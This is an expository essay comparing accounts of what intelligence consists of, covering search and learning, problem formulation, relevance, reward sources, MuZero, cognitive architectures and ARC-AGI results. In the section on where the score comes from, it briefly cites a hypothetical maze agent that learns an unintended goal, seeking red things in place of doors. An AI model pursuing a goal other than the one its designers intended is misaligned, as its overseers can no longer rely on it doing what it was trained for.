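Colouring the squares alternately black and white, as on a chessboard, gives a different formulation that makes the answer almost immediate. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. The covering is therefore impossible, and the proof doesn't require placing any dominoes. Batchelder and Alexander's version of the puzzle describes a plain array of squares,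 so the solver has to come up with the colouring.

In 1990, Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon found that people working on this puzzle reached the proof sooner when the squares were labeled alternately "bread" and "butter" than when the board was blank. The labels didn't change the rules or the possible moves, but they drew attention to the property that mattered.

The obvious formulation makes the search long in the chessboard puzzle and hopeless in another of Batchelder and Alexander's puzzles. Three switches outside a closed closet control three bulbs inside, and the solver must match them but may open the door only once. If a bulb can only be lit or unlit, one look divides the three bulbs into at most two groups, so no setting of the switches identifies them all. The solver can instead leave one switch on for several minutes, turn it off, turn on a second and open the door. One bulb is then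 lit, one is dark but warm, and one is dark and cold. A solver who had not thought of heat would never find this solution, even by searching thoroughly through the switch settings.

Batchelder had watched more than 2,000 students attempt such puzzles, and he and Alexander conclude that very little is known about how people find a better formulation. They contrast these puzzles with move problems, for which psychologists have had a computational theory since the General Problem Solver.

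Experiments on simpler tasks do show people choosing how to represent a problem. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, had people find their way through mazes drawn on a screen. They propose that people plan with only some of the obstacles in mind, and that the best set of obstacles, c, has the highest value of

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the plan that looks best to someone who considers only the obstacles in c, U is how well that plan works in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in c. Suppose U is minus the number of steps. Someone who considers no obstacles runs into a wall and takes 20 steps. Considering obstacle A reduces this to 14, and considering obstacle B as well doesn't shorten the route further. Subtracting |c| from U gives −20, −15 and −16, so the person should think about A and ignore B.

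In one experiment, 161 people each navigated twelve mazes and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They generally gave higher ratings to the obstacles that the formula included. Ho and colleagues then designed mazes in which an obstacle far from the best route still mattered for planning. The formula helped predict what people remembered, and removing it from a combined statistical model worsened the fit more than removing any of ten alternatives.

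This is good evidence that people adjust the representation as well as the plan. Ho and colleagues describe two nested processes, an outer one that chooses which obstacles to include and an inner one that plans around them. But the positions, moves and goal were the same in every representation, so people decided only which walls to think about, not what counted as a wall, a move or success. Ho and colleagues also leave open how people find a good representation.

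### Deciding what is relevant

In the mazes, everything that could matter was visible on the screen. Most situations contain far more than anyone could consider, and AI researchers met this difficulty early as the frame problem. The original version, from 1969, concerned programs that reason in formal logic. Such a program must be given statements of what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Moving a cup, for example, does not change the cup's colour or the position of the table. With 100 possible actions and 50 facts about the room, a programmer might have to write nearly 5,000 statements about what stays the same. Logicians later found workable ways round this, such as a general rule that facts persist unless something changes them.

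Philosophers took up a broader version of the problem that no such rule solves, which is how a thinker ignores what doesn't matter. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Our Frame Problem* gives the example of making coffee. It doesn't occur to the person making it that an evil genius may have poisoned it, because that possibility is irrelevant. A robot that had to deduce that the possibility was irrelevant would first have to consider it, along with endless other irrelevant facts, and would never make the coffee.

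*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) argues that no algorithm can fully capture how organisms judge relevance. Algorithms, they say, work in a "small world" where someone has already defined every problem, whereas organisms live in a "large world". The features that might matter in a large world cannot be listed in advance, and they share no property that a program could test for. Rules of thumb don't help, because applying one requires first recognising what kind of situation this is. An algorithm could search for the right search space, but that search would need a space of its own, and so on without end. Since organisms do judge relevance, Jaeger and colleagues conclude that organisms must do so by some means other than computation.

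They connect the ability to recognize what is relevant with being alive. Relevance depends on a goal, and in their view only organisms have goals of their own, because an organism has to keep producing and repairing itself to survive. They add that an organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it continually shape one another, so nobody could specify all three beforehand.

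A reviewer of *Naturalizing relevance realization* objects that the paper relies on the classical notion of computation and ignores less conventional ways of processing information. The reviewer hopes to solve the problem of relevance within a broader computational account. This would weaken the paper's conclusion, but the reviewer would need to describe such a system.

A more serious problem is that the conclusion goes further than the premises. Jaeger and colleagues give reasons to doubt that anyone could write a complete formal theory of relevance for every situation. Even without such a theory, an algorithm could still judge relevance as well as an organism does, because organisms also often miss what matters. The comparison with Gödel's incompleteness theorems has the same weakness. Those theorems imply that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved,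 but they don't show that mathematicians can prove all of those truths.

Organisms would also face the infinite regress if nothing stopped it. A bacterium can swim towards sugar without first choosing among all the chemicals it might have detected, because evolution gave it a sensor for sugar. If evolution can stop the regress for a bacterium, a designer or a training process can presumably stop it for a program. A language model asked how to make coffee doesn't list possible poisons and reject each one either. Goals, actions and opportunities depend on one another, but that alone is no obstacle, since computers regularly simulate processes whose parts affect one another, such as wind and air pressure.

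Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can mimic judgements of relevance, but they consider the mimicry superficial. For the claim about design, though, a sufficiently good imitation would be enough. Their most direct challenge to the two-part division doesn't depend on whether cognition is computation. They argue that a searcher needs some way to leave things out before it starts, and that it can't do this by deducing that each item is irrelevant, because it would then already be considering everything.

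### Where the score comes from

Choosing what to do requires preferences as well as predictions. Suppose one walk to work takes 20 minutes and another takes 25 but follows a river. Someone with a perfect world model could predict both walks in every detail and still have no reason to choose either, unless they also had a view about whether the river is worth the extra five minutes.

Ho and colleagues' formula contains a judgement of this kind. It applies a penalty of one step for every obstacle a person keeps in mind, which is low enough to make obstacle A worth considering. If the penalty were seven steps, considering A would give −14 − 7 = −21, and it would be better to ignore every obstacle and walk into the wall. The search for the best representation cannot set this penalty, because comparing representations already requires it.

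Learning can extend an existing standard. In the example of an agent walking through three rooms, the agent learned that room B was worth 0.9 and room A 0.81, but only because someone had decided that reaching the exit was worth 1. A value function estimates future reward, so it cannot be the original source of that reward.

Engineers can also train a network to predict the scores human raters would give, then use its predictions as a reward. The network learns the standard, but people supply the ratings, and engineers chose matching those ratings as the aim. A proof checker scores mathematical proofs, but a person still has to decide which theorems are worth proving.

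Training can produce goals that nobody intended. In a hypothetical example from Hubinger and colleagues, a maze agent meant to reach doors learns to seek red things instead. This supports the two-part division, because the agent acquired its goal by learning. But the designers' reward drove that learning, and after training the goal has a separate role, because the agent uses it to rank plans.

In animals, bodily needs supply part of the score, as when hunger raises the value of food. Jaeger and colleagues trace such standards to survival, since the right action for a living thing must at least keep it alive. This accounts well for eating and fleeing, but less well for staying up all night over a chess problem or risking death for a stranger. Even if all human goals grew indirectly out of survival, a person deciding between the two routes would still need a preference.

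### Can search and learning produce the rest?

Sutton would answer all these cases with his advice to build in only general methods, not ideas about things like objects or symmetries. The search for good approximations to the world, he writes, "should be by our methods, not by us". On this view, search and learning can discover a good formulation or a sense of relevance, so a list of what to build in doesn't need to include them.

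Experience can supply formulations. In another of Batchelder and Alexander's puzzles, a worm must eat its way through all 27 small cubes that make up a larger cube of cheese, three along each edge. It starts at a corner, always moves to a cube that shares a wall with the last one, and wants to finish in the middle. Someone who learned the formulation from the chessboard puzzle can reuse it here by colouring the small cubes alternately in two colours. The corner's colour then covers 14 cubes and the other colour 13. Because each move changes colour, a path through all 27 has to begin and end on the more common colour. The middle cube has the other colour, so the worm cannot finish there from any starting point.

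Sutton's own example of computer vision fits the division less neatly, because the designers still supplied some of the form in which the network learns, though far less than their predecessors did. He writes that modern networks discard handmade features and use only convolution and certain kinds of invariances. Convolution applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, which builds in a symmetry, the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears.

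DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, provides a good test of Sutton's answer because its search uses a learned world model, where AlphaZero's used the rules of the game. The program has three trained functions:

s₀ = h(observations)

(sₖ₊₁, rₖ₊₁) = g(sₖ, aₖ)

(pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ)

In MuZero, the function h turns observations into an internal state. The function g takes a state and an imagined action and predicts the next state and the immediate reward. The function f gives a policy and a value for each state. To choose a move, MuZero runs a tree search much like AlphaZero's, but it uses g to compute each step down the tree.

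In training, MuZero runs the actions from stored games through g and adjusts all three functions together so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the values match the outcomes that followed, and the policies match the visit shares from the search. It doesn't have to predict the board or the screen, so its internal states can leave out anything that doesn't affect its predictions of reward, value and policy, such as decorative scenery in a video game. To this extent, the program learns from reward what is relevant.

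MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and achieved the best results at the time on a set of 57 Atari video games. These results strongly support Sutton's advice to engineers, because they show that a program can learn a world model good enough for expert play without anyone writing the rules into its search.

However, MuZero still uses a world model when it plays. Without g, the function that predicts the next state, its tree search could not look past the current position. Training produced this model, but predicting the next state is neither search, which compares candidates, nor learning, which makes a lasting change. AlphaZero's search needs the same kind of prediction and gets it from the game rules, which programmers supplied. Calling MuZero's model "learned" therefore identifies where it came from but not its function, which is the same in both programs.

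The parts of an ordinary object are also different from the steps used to make it. A carpenter makes a table by sawing and gluing, but the table consists of a top and legs. Listing sawing and gluing as the components of a table would confuse the steps with the parts.

A defender could reply that h, g and f all belong to the learning part, because training shaped them all. This reasonably describes how engineers built MuZero. Applied to the finished program, however, it groups a description of the present, a prediction of the future and a judgement of value together because all three were learned. The three functions are not completely separate, either. Since f works only on the internal states that h and g produce, an engineer could not replace g with the true rules and leave f unchanged.

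MuZero's designers still supplied the rewards, the list of possible actions and, in board games, the legal moves in the current position. They also decided that the program should have a world model and search with it. Sutton's answer may eventually extend to all of these, but each needs its own demonstration. MuZero provides one for the world model, a partial one for relevance, and none for the source of the reward.

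### Search over representations

Another reply is that formulating a problem is itself a search, through representations instead of moves. Kaplan and Simon took this view of the chessboard problem and suggested that solvers look for features that stay the same across failed attempts. After someone has placed 30 dominoes, the two remaining squares always have the same colour, and noticing this leads towards the proof.

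Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2003), in *What makes an insight problem?*, doubt that this suggestion is general, because it is unclear what constant features would help with other puzzles. They propose that people use a form of hill-climbing, choosing moves that seem to make enough progress. The nine-dot problem is to draw four connected straight lines through a square of nine dots without lifting the pencil. The lines must cross out an average of 2.25 dots each, so a first line through a row of three looks good. The second and third lines continue round the edge of the square and cross out two new dots each, which is exactly the rate needed for the remaining dots. Only the last line fails, because two dots remain and it can reach just one.

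After enough failures, people try lines that make less immediate progress, including some that extend beyond the square. Lines beyond the square were always allowed, but people had no apparent need to consider them. They tend to repeat such a line if that attempt crossed out more dots than earlier ones. On this account, ordinary search explains both why people stay with a poor representation at first and why they later leave it.

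Further evidence comes from a puzzle in which a solver has three moves to make each of six coins touch exactly two others, either by forming a ring or by forming two separate groups of three. Chronicle and colleagues counted 7,426 legal sequences of moves, of which 2 lead to the ring and 176 to two groups. Random moves would find two groups about 1.9% of the time and the ring about 0.015% of the time. The researchers nevertheless concluded that people have trouble thinking of the two-group solution because they hill-climb. They had demonstrated their account only on puzzles that require no expertise. They thought it could extend further, but these experiments don't show whether it covers problems in science or engineering.

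*Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020) treats breaking a task into smaller ones as a search of this kind. Someone walking from work to the post office might first plan a route to a familiar café and then continue from there. In one simulated grid, adding one well-chosen intermediate goal reduced the number of squares examined from 49 to 26 for a systematic search, and from 28 to 13 for A*.

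Correa and colleagues found the best intermediate goals in small environments by trying every possible set. This takes far more computation than the goals save on a single journey, so, as with amortisation, the search is worthwhile only if the goals serve many journeys. Before the search began, the researchers had also specified the locations, the connections between them and the journeys a person might make.

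Any search over representations needs a space of representations, a way to generate them and a standard for scoring them. If another search had to provide these, it would need its own space, generator and standard. Jaeger and colleagues consider this regress fatal.

Scoring alone can be a problem at the first level. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) point out that exactly evaluating a simplified representation requires simulating every object, after which the simplification is no longer needed. With seven obstacles, there are also 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of obstacles to consider.

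Their model avoids this by building the representation during planning, without comparing different representations. It begins with the start, the goal and any fixed walls, then simulates moving one step at a time. After every step it scans the area just ahead, adds any obstacle it finds there and gradually drops obstacles it has not used recently.

Chen and colleagues tested this on data from Ho's mazes. In two experiments, obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them, so the researchers could record which ones they looked at. The new model's predictions correlated with people's behaviour at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the best version of Ho's model. In a memory experiment, the two models were almost equal, at 0.95 and 0.93. The new model also represented fewer obstacles on average, without producing worse plans.

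The regress therefore doesn't have to be infinite. In Chen and colleagues' model it stops at a visual scan, which adds whatever lies in the way. But the scan works because only nearby objects affect one another in these tasks and the whole scene stays visible. The whole board is visible in the chessboard puzzle too, but the method doesn't work there, because looking at the squares around the last domino reveals more squares without suggesting that we count colours.

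The Foresight Institute post describes a similar limit in programs that search for new concepts. A well-prepared search can invent one fairly sophisticated concept, but inventing the next one requires new preparation. Engineers can do this preparation themselves or train a system to do some of it, so for them the limit is an inconvenience. Anyone making the claim about cognition, however, has to explain what prepares the search in a mind. Evolution, a selection process, is the obvious candidate for the most basic preparation, such as dividing a scene into objects. But that selection happened before the solver was born, so it cannot be part of what the solver does when looking at the board.

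## Fuller lists of the components of cognition

If search and learning leave out parts of intelligence, an obvious remedy is a longer list of components. Researchers have proposed many such lists, including one by Sutton himself. The lists vary in length, but they vary more in the kind of thing they contain. Some contain the parts of a machine, while others contain the abilities of a person or the knowledge that children have early in life.

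### Sutton's four parts

In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, Sutton (2022) proposes a model that he thinks psychology, AI, economics, control theory and neuroscience already largely share. It describes anything that makes decisions in pursuit of a goal and contains nothing specific to one organism or one kind of world. Its four internal parts are perception, a policy, a value function and a world model.

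*The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, by Sutton and colleagues, explains what these parts do in a slightly larger design. Perception combines the latest observation with earlier experience into a state, a summary of the agent's situation that all the other parts use. The value function helps to train the policy. Perception and one policy are enough for a minimal agent, because together they turn observations into actions. The larger design also allows extra policies, each with its own value function, so an agent can practise things other than maximising its reward.

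Neither search nor learning is on this list. Learning changes the parts, and planning uses the world model to improve the policy or choose an action. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on alternatives to language models, makes a similar distinction, describing a world model as something a mind carries and reinforcement learning as something a mind does. A full account would therefore include the parts, the processes, and which parts each process acts on.

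Sutton told Sequoia Capital that having a goal, like learning, is a central part of the mind. In his model, however, the goal reaches the agent as a reward from outside, so the list of internal parts doesn't explain where the goal comes from.

Sequoia Capital also reports his view that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. This is best read as a rough judgement, because there is no agreed way to measure fractions of intelligence. If it means one part out of four, it is hard to say which one. A language model has a policy, since it maps the preceding text to the next word, and its activations summarise that text much as perception summarises experience. Whether it has a world model depends on whether predicting what people write counts as predicting what will happen.

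### Two designs for a whole agent

A cognitive architecture is a proposal about the fixed machinery of a mind, such as its memories and the procedures that use them. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) estimates that there are around three hundred architectures and compares 84 of them. *A Standard Model of the Mind* (Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom, 2017) describes what Soar, ACT-R and Sigma have in common. This shared design, now called the Common Model of Cognition, has five parts: perception, motor control, working memory, declarative memory for facts and events, and procedural memory for skills.

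These parts communicate mainly through working memory. About every 50 milliseconds, procedural memory compares its rules with the contents of working memory and selects one action, such as recalling a fact or starting a movement. Longer thinking is a sequence of these steps. Laird and colleagues explicitly leave out a separate planning module, so search in their model consists of many of these small steps. The model has no separate learning module either, because each long-term memory has its own ways of changing.

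Brain scans provide some evidence for this list. Andrea Stocco and colleagues (2021) matched its parts to brain regions, then used scans of 200 people doing seven tasks to test whether the regions influenced one another along the routes the model predicts. The model fitted the scans better than six alternative patterns of connections on every task. This supports the model's connections more than the functions it assigns to the regions, since a region could have the predicted connections and still do a different job.

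Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) gives prediction a larger role. It describes a system with six modules: perception, a world model, short-term memory, an actor, a cost module and a configurator. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the results, and the cost module scores them. The actor then adjusts the sequence to lower the predicted cost. In familiar situations, the actor can skip these steps and respond at once with a trained policy.

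The cost module has two parts. One is an intrinsic cost, comparable to pain or hunger, that training can't change. The other learns to predict future intrinsic cost. LeCun thus places the original source of the score inside the agent, whereas Sutton's model places it outside.

The configurator is a weaker part of the design. It prepares the other modules for the task and sets subgoals, but LeCun leaves open how it would learn to break a task down. Search also depends on the task being broken down beforehand, and does not do this itself.

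Nobody has built the complete design. Transformer describes progress on the world model, which predicts a compressed description of what comes next instead of every pixel or word. A robot using one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move particular objects it had not seen before. This result is evidence for one or two of the six modules, and according to the article, planning with such models is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks.

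### Knowledge and levels

*Building machines that learn and think like people* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) proposes a set of ingredients instead of modules. Two of them are bodies of knowledge that appear early in childhood. Intuitive physics includes the expectation that objects are solid and continue to exist, and intuitive psychology includes the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. Other ingredients concern how people learn, which they do by building causal models, combining familiar pieces into new ideas, and using what they have learned to learn faster. Lake and colleagues also want these models to work quickly, partly through amortisation, which means training networks to predict the results of slow reasoning.

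Lake and colleagues give the example of a child who watches an expert play a new video game. The child assumes that the figure on the screen is trying to get something, and this immediately suggests which objects are good and which are bad. Someone who believes in search and learning could say that the child had learned this assumption earlier. Lake and colleagues would not object, because their argument doesn't require the knowledge to be innate. They claim it is available before the task begins and makes further learning much faster.

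Their list has a narrower purpose than Sutton's. They address AI that draws on human cognition and say that their article has little bearing on other approaches. They judged that the neural networks of the time lacked many of the ingredients, but this was before modern language models, so it doesn't show which ingredients current systems have.

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) lists five levels of organization: code, sensory modalities such as vision, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Each level depends on the ones below it. For example, thoughts combine concepts, and deliberation is a sequence of thoughts, so an engineer could not remove concepts and keep thoughts.

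Yudkowsky criticizes the search for a single essence of intelligence as "physics envy". Physicists often succeed by finding a simple law beneath many phenomena, but he thinks intelligence resembles a body with many organs, where removing one such as the heart kills the person rather than making them slightly less efficient. He thinks search trees and neural networks became standard tools because they work without much other machinery, so researchers can use them alone. A part that helps only within a larger system is harder to reuse.

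This is a good reason not to infer from the popularity of search and learning that they are sufficient. But his evidence comes mostly from evolution and the failures of earlier AI, and researchers have since got much further with general training methods than he seems to have expected. Training may nevertheless build many specialised parts inside a network, in which case a simple method would have produced a complicated mind.

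### A puzzle solver made from three principles

Few short lists of the components of cognition have become working programs that contain little besides those components. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes one such program, AlexNot, which Case and Danger built in 2026. It solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar rules. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid.

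AlexNot contains no neural network. An evolutionary search generates small programs that might describe the change, and pattern matchers guide the search with basic concepts such as movement and counting. Programs score higher when they compress the examples better, so they should be short and make few errors.

Suppose three examples each end in a grid of 10 by 10 cells, with ten possible colours. Storing the results cell by cell takes about 1,000 bits. A 20-bit program that gets ten cells wrong also needs ten corrections of about 11 bits each, for a total of roughly 134 bits. A 40-bit program without errors needs no corrections, so it compresses the examples better.

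Search is only one of AlexNot's three principles. Compression sets the scoring standard, and the pattern matchers partly fill the role of AlphaGo Zero's trained policy. Case and Danger describe AlexNot as purely symbolic, with its knowledge written as code, so people supplied both the standard and the matchers before the program saw a puzzle. AlexNot learns in that it finds a rule from examples, but it didn't learn much of what guides it.

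AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, for $0.000035 each. Case and Danger consider this on par with the top three results in the 2025 competition. ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists those results as 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, so AlexNot's score would fall just above third place. The comparison is also loose because the competitors faced a private set of puzzles. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the neural program that won in 2025, the combination scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, which suggests the two programs solve partly different puzzles.

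The leading results are now much higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of that year's competition scored 91.25% on the private set and that four teams passed 85%. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. AlexNot therefore shows that a cheap program built on three principles can solve some reasoning puzzles, but it gives no reason to think those principles are enough for most of them. Its total score also doesn't show how much each principle contributes.

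Errors by language models offer some evidence that search and compression can fail separately. ARC-AGI-3, a later test, puts a system into games without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that Opus 4.7 compressed what it saw into a definite but wrong theory. GPT-5.5 produced a wider range of ideas, and in one game it recognised that the screen worked like a mirror. But it didn't commit to that idea, and went on to consider Tetris, Frogger and Pong. Both models are now out of date, and ARC Prize interpreted their behaviour without testing a mechanism. Still, the contrast is informative, because GPT-5.5 already had the right idea in that game and more ideas would not have helped it.

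### Abilities and mechanisms

Other lists start from what people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten equally weighted abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

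Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also has ten categories, but different ones: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses), problem solving and social cognition. It proposes comparing AI systems with people on each ability. Learning is one of the ten, and search would contribute to several others, including reasoning and problem solving.

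Hendrycks and colleagues took their categories from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which rests on factor analysis. Researchers give many tests to many people and calculate how strongly the scores on each pair of tests correlate. If people who do well on vocabulary also tend to do well on general knowledge, but less reliably on mental rotation, the first two tests may reflect a common factor. John Carroll's 1993 survey reanalysed more than 460 sets of results this way, so the evidence that certain scores correlate is very strong.

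A factor need not be a mechanism, though. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that many independent elements can look like one general ability. Suppose the mind contains 100 unrelated elements, each of which varies equally from person to person. Each test draws on 60 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of those 60. Two tests then share 60 × 60/100 = 36 elements on average, so their scores correlate at about 36/60 = 0.6. Because every pair of tests shows a similar correlation, factor analysis would produce a single general factor, although no single part of the mind corresponds to it.

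In a conversation with Sutton published by AIhub, a speaker suggested that general intelligence in people is similarly a set of common strategies and talents that happens to cover a wide range of tasks. Correlations alone can't show whether this is right or whether there is a single underlying mechanism.

Factor analysis can also miss a mechanism. It works on differences between people, so a part that everyone has in much the same form produces no factor. Yudkowsky argues that the most important parts may be of this kind, because complicated organs can evolve only if nearly everyone has the genes for them. If an eye needed five separate genes and each occurred in only 20% of people, one person in 3,125 would have all five. He concludes that AI research should aim to explain what separates a human from an amoeba, not what makes one human slightly smarter than another.

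In AI systems, the same ability can come from a different mechanism. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it a very long prompt, which relies on working memory instead. A user may notice no difference until the material no longer fits in the prompt. And since AI systems don't have human brains or upbringings, they can be much better at one ability than at another that goes with it in people, as GPT-5's marks for mathematics and memory show.

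The lists in the last two rows of the table help identify what a system can't yet do, but they give little guidance on how to build the missing abilities.

| List | Parts | Kind of thing | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Perception, policy, value function, world model | Mechanisms | Agreement across five fields; programs with similar parts |
| Common Model of Cognition | Perception, motor control, working memory, declarative memory, procedural memory | Mechanisms | Agreement among three architectures; brain scans |
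| LeCun | Perception, world model, short-term memory, actor, cost module, configurator | Mechanisms | Tests of the world model; no complete system |
| Lake and colleagues | Intuitive physics and psychology, causal models, compositionality, learning-to-learn, fast inference | Knowledge and ways of acquiring and using it | Research on children and on human learning |
| Yudkowsky | Code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts, deliberation | Levels of organisation | Arguments from evolution and engineering |
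| Case and Danger | Compression, search, pattern matching | Principles, each with a mechanism in one program | 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Knowledge, literacy, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing, speed | Abilities | Correlations between human test scores |
| Google DeepMind | Perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving, social cognition | Abilities, some of which are also processes | Research in psychology and neuroscience |

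### Finding a route through an unfamiliar city

Applying the lists to one task makes their differences clearer. A visitor arrives by train in a city she doesn't know and wants to walk to a museum. She studies a map in the station, which shows a short route over an old bridge and a longer one over a new bridge. She sets off for the old bridge, finds it closed, and takes the new one. The next day, she goes straight to the new bridge.

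"Search plus learning" explains this well. She compared two routes, chose the shorter, searched again when the bridge was closed, and remembered the result. But suppose she also got lost at the start because she thought she had left by the north exit when she had left by the south. Her search might have been perfect but started from the wrong place. One can say that she had not learned where she was, but that names the problem without explaining it.

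In Sutton's model, perception handles this by estimating the state, which here includes which exit she used. Suppose both exits seemed equally likely at first. The map shows a fountain outside the north exit, and a crowd would hide it from someone standing there one time in five. If she sees no fountain, the probability that she is at the south exit is 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 83%. She should then plan from the south exit, or look for another landmark before committing.

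The world model represents the streets and bridges and predicts where each turn leads. The value function can give the short route a lower value because it climbs a steep hill and she has a heavy suitcase. The policy keeps her on the pavement without any planning. But the overall model does not explain why her state consists of streets and junctions rather than doors and paving stones, or why she wants to see the museum at all.

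The Common Model of Cognition explains different events on a walk. A walker may hold a list of turns in working memory and lose the last one when someone speaks to her. She may know how to read a map, which is procedural knowledge, but fail to recall the name of the bridge, which is declarative knowledge. Because in the model she selects only one action at a time, checking her memory while crossing a busy road should slow her down. A ten-minute walk would involve about 12,000 such selections.

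The model specifies much less about which route she prefers. It has no separate world model or value function, so anyone simulating her walk has to write rules for reading the map and choosing a bridge. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found this to be a common problem with cognitive architectures. Readers often can't tell from published descriptions whether an ability comes from the architecture or from something its users added for one application. Two people could write quite different map-reading rules that are both consistent with the Common Model.

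The lists make different predictions about what would help her. A "you are here" arrow should help if she has misjudged where she is, written directions if she forgets turns, and more time with the map if she compares routes badly. An ability list would show at most that she has trouble with spatial tasks. The fuller models are more useful than the two-part account to the extent that they predict which remedy will work.

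Neither fuller model explains much about how someone asks a passer-by for directions. The person asking has to guess who is likely to live in the area, and whether a hesitant answer means the passer-by doesn't know. Lake and colleagues' account of intuitive psychology describes the knowledge this requires but doesn't specify a procedure for using it.

### What a fuller list needs

This comparison implies, first, that a list of components must use a single level of description. If a list puts "learning" beside "problem solving", the same event can count under both. The visitor solves her problem on the second day because of what she learned on the first, so a low score in one category could be due to a weakness in the other. Lists of parts, processes, abilities and knowledge can all be useful, but a theory should keep them apart and explain how they relate.

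A list of mechanisms also needs to state what each part receives and what it passes on. Schema, the software described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is a good example. It has a language model turn the coloured grid of a game into objects and variables, and then write the rules of the game as a program. It tests the program against the moves made so far and plans inside it. The planner therefore receives a program that can be checked against the recorded moves.

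Zeng and colleagues report that Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.35% without changing the model's parameters. The higher score is self-reported, and ARC Prize has not verified it. They also gave games that scored below 80 a second run on a stronger setting and kept the better result, which helped raise the score. Because Schema adds several parts at once, the gain doesn't show which of them mattered.

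Showing that parts are separable requires changing one at a time, as in the tests of a clean split. Faisal reports results that come closer to this. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 under standard conditions and 100% with software that lets it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8% to 97.5% with similar software. This is fairly good evidence that memory between moves is a part engineers can change without changing the trained network. The companies' software may do more than preserve memory, so the comparison is less exact than switching off AlphaGo Zero's search.

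It is harder to show that a list covers everything intelligence requires, because, as Kotseruba and Tsotsos point out, there is no comprehensive list of the required capabilities to check it against. They describe a Facebook team that chose communication and learning as the general characteristics to develop first, and only learning is also in Sutton's pair. The best available substitute is to state which tasks a list should cover and then look for events its components cannot explain, such as the visitor's mistake about the exit.

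Finally, no entry should merely restate the task. "Problem solving" does not explain how anyone solves a problem, and a "navigation module" would not explain how the visitor reached the museum. LeCun's configurator may have the same fault until someone specifies how it chooses subgoals. A name taken from a task can also be misleading. Yudkowsky discusses a brain region associated with recognising faces. Evidence from brain damage suggested that people also use it to acquire other kinds of very fine visual expertise, so the label "face recogniser" would be incomplete.

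### The cost of more parts

Longer lists make coverage easier, but they can also make a theory harder to refute, because with enough entries any behaviour fits somewhere. If the visitor gets lost, a theorist with ten categories can see what happened and then choose whether to blame attention, memory, perception or executive functions. The single term "search", in its widest sense, has the same weakness.

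AlexNot's scoring rule suggests remedying this by penalizing a theory for its complexity as well as its errors. Statisticians do something similar with the Bayesian information criterion, which favors adding k adjustable settings to a model only if they make the data more than n^(k/2) times as probable, where n is the number of observations. Suppose a researcher has recorded 200 choices by people walking through a city, and a proposed working-memory part has two settings, its capacity and its rate of forgetting. The criterion favors keeping the part only if it makes the full set of choices more than 200 times as probable. Making each choice 2.7% more probable, on average, is enough to meet this threshold.

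The rule penalises needless parts without favouring short lists as such. Yudkowsky, who argues for more complex theories, also warns that complexity for its own sake is "worse than useless". However, the rule applies only to theories that assign probabilities to what people or machines will do, and most of the lists in the table are not yet that specific. Architectures such as ACT-R can be, once someone writes the rules for a particular task, but those rules also count towards the model's complexity.
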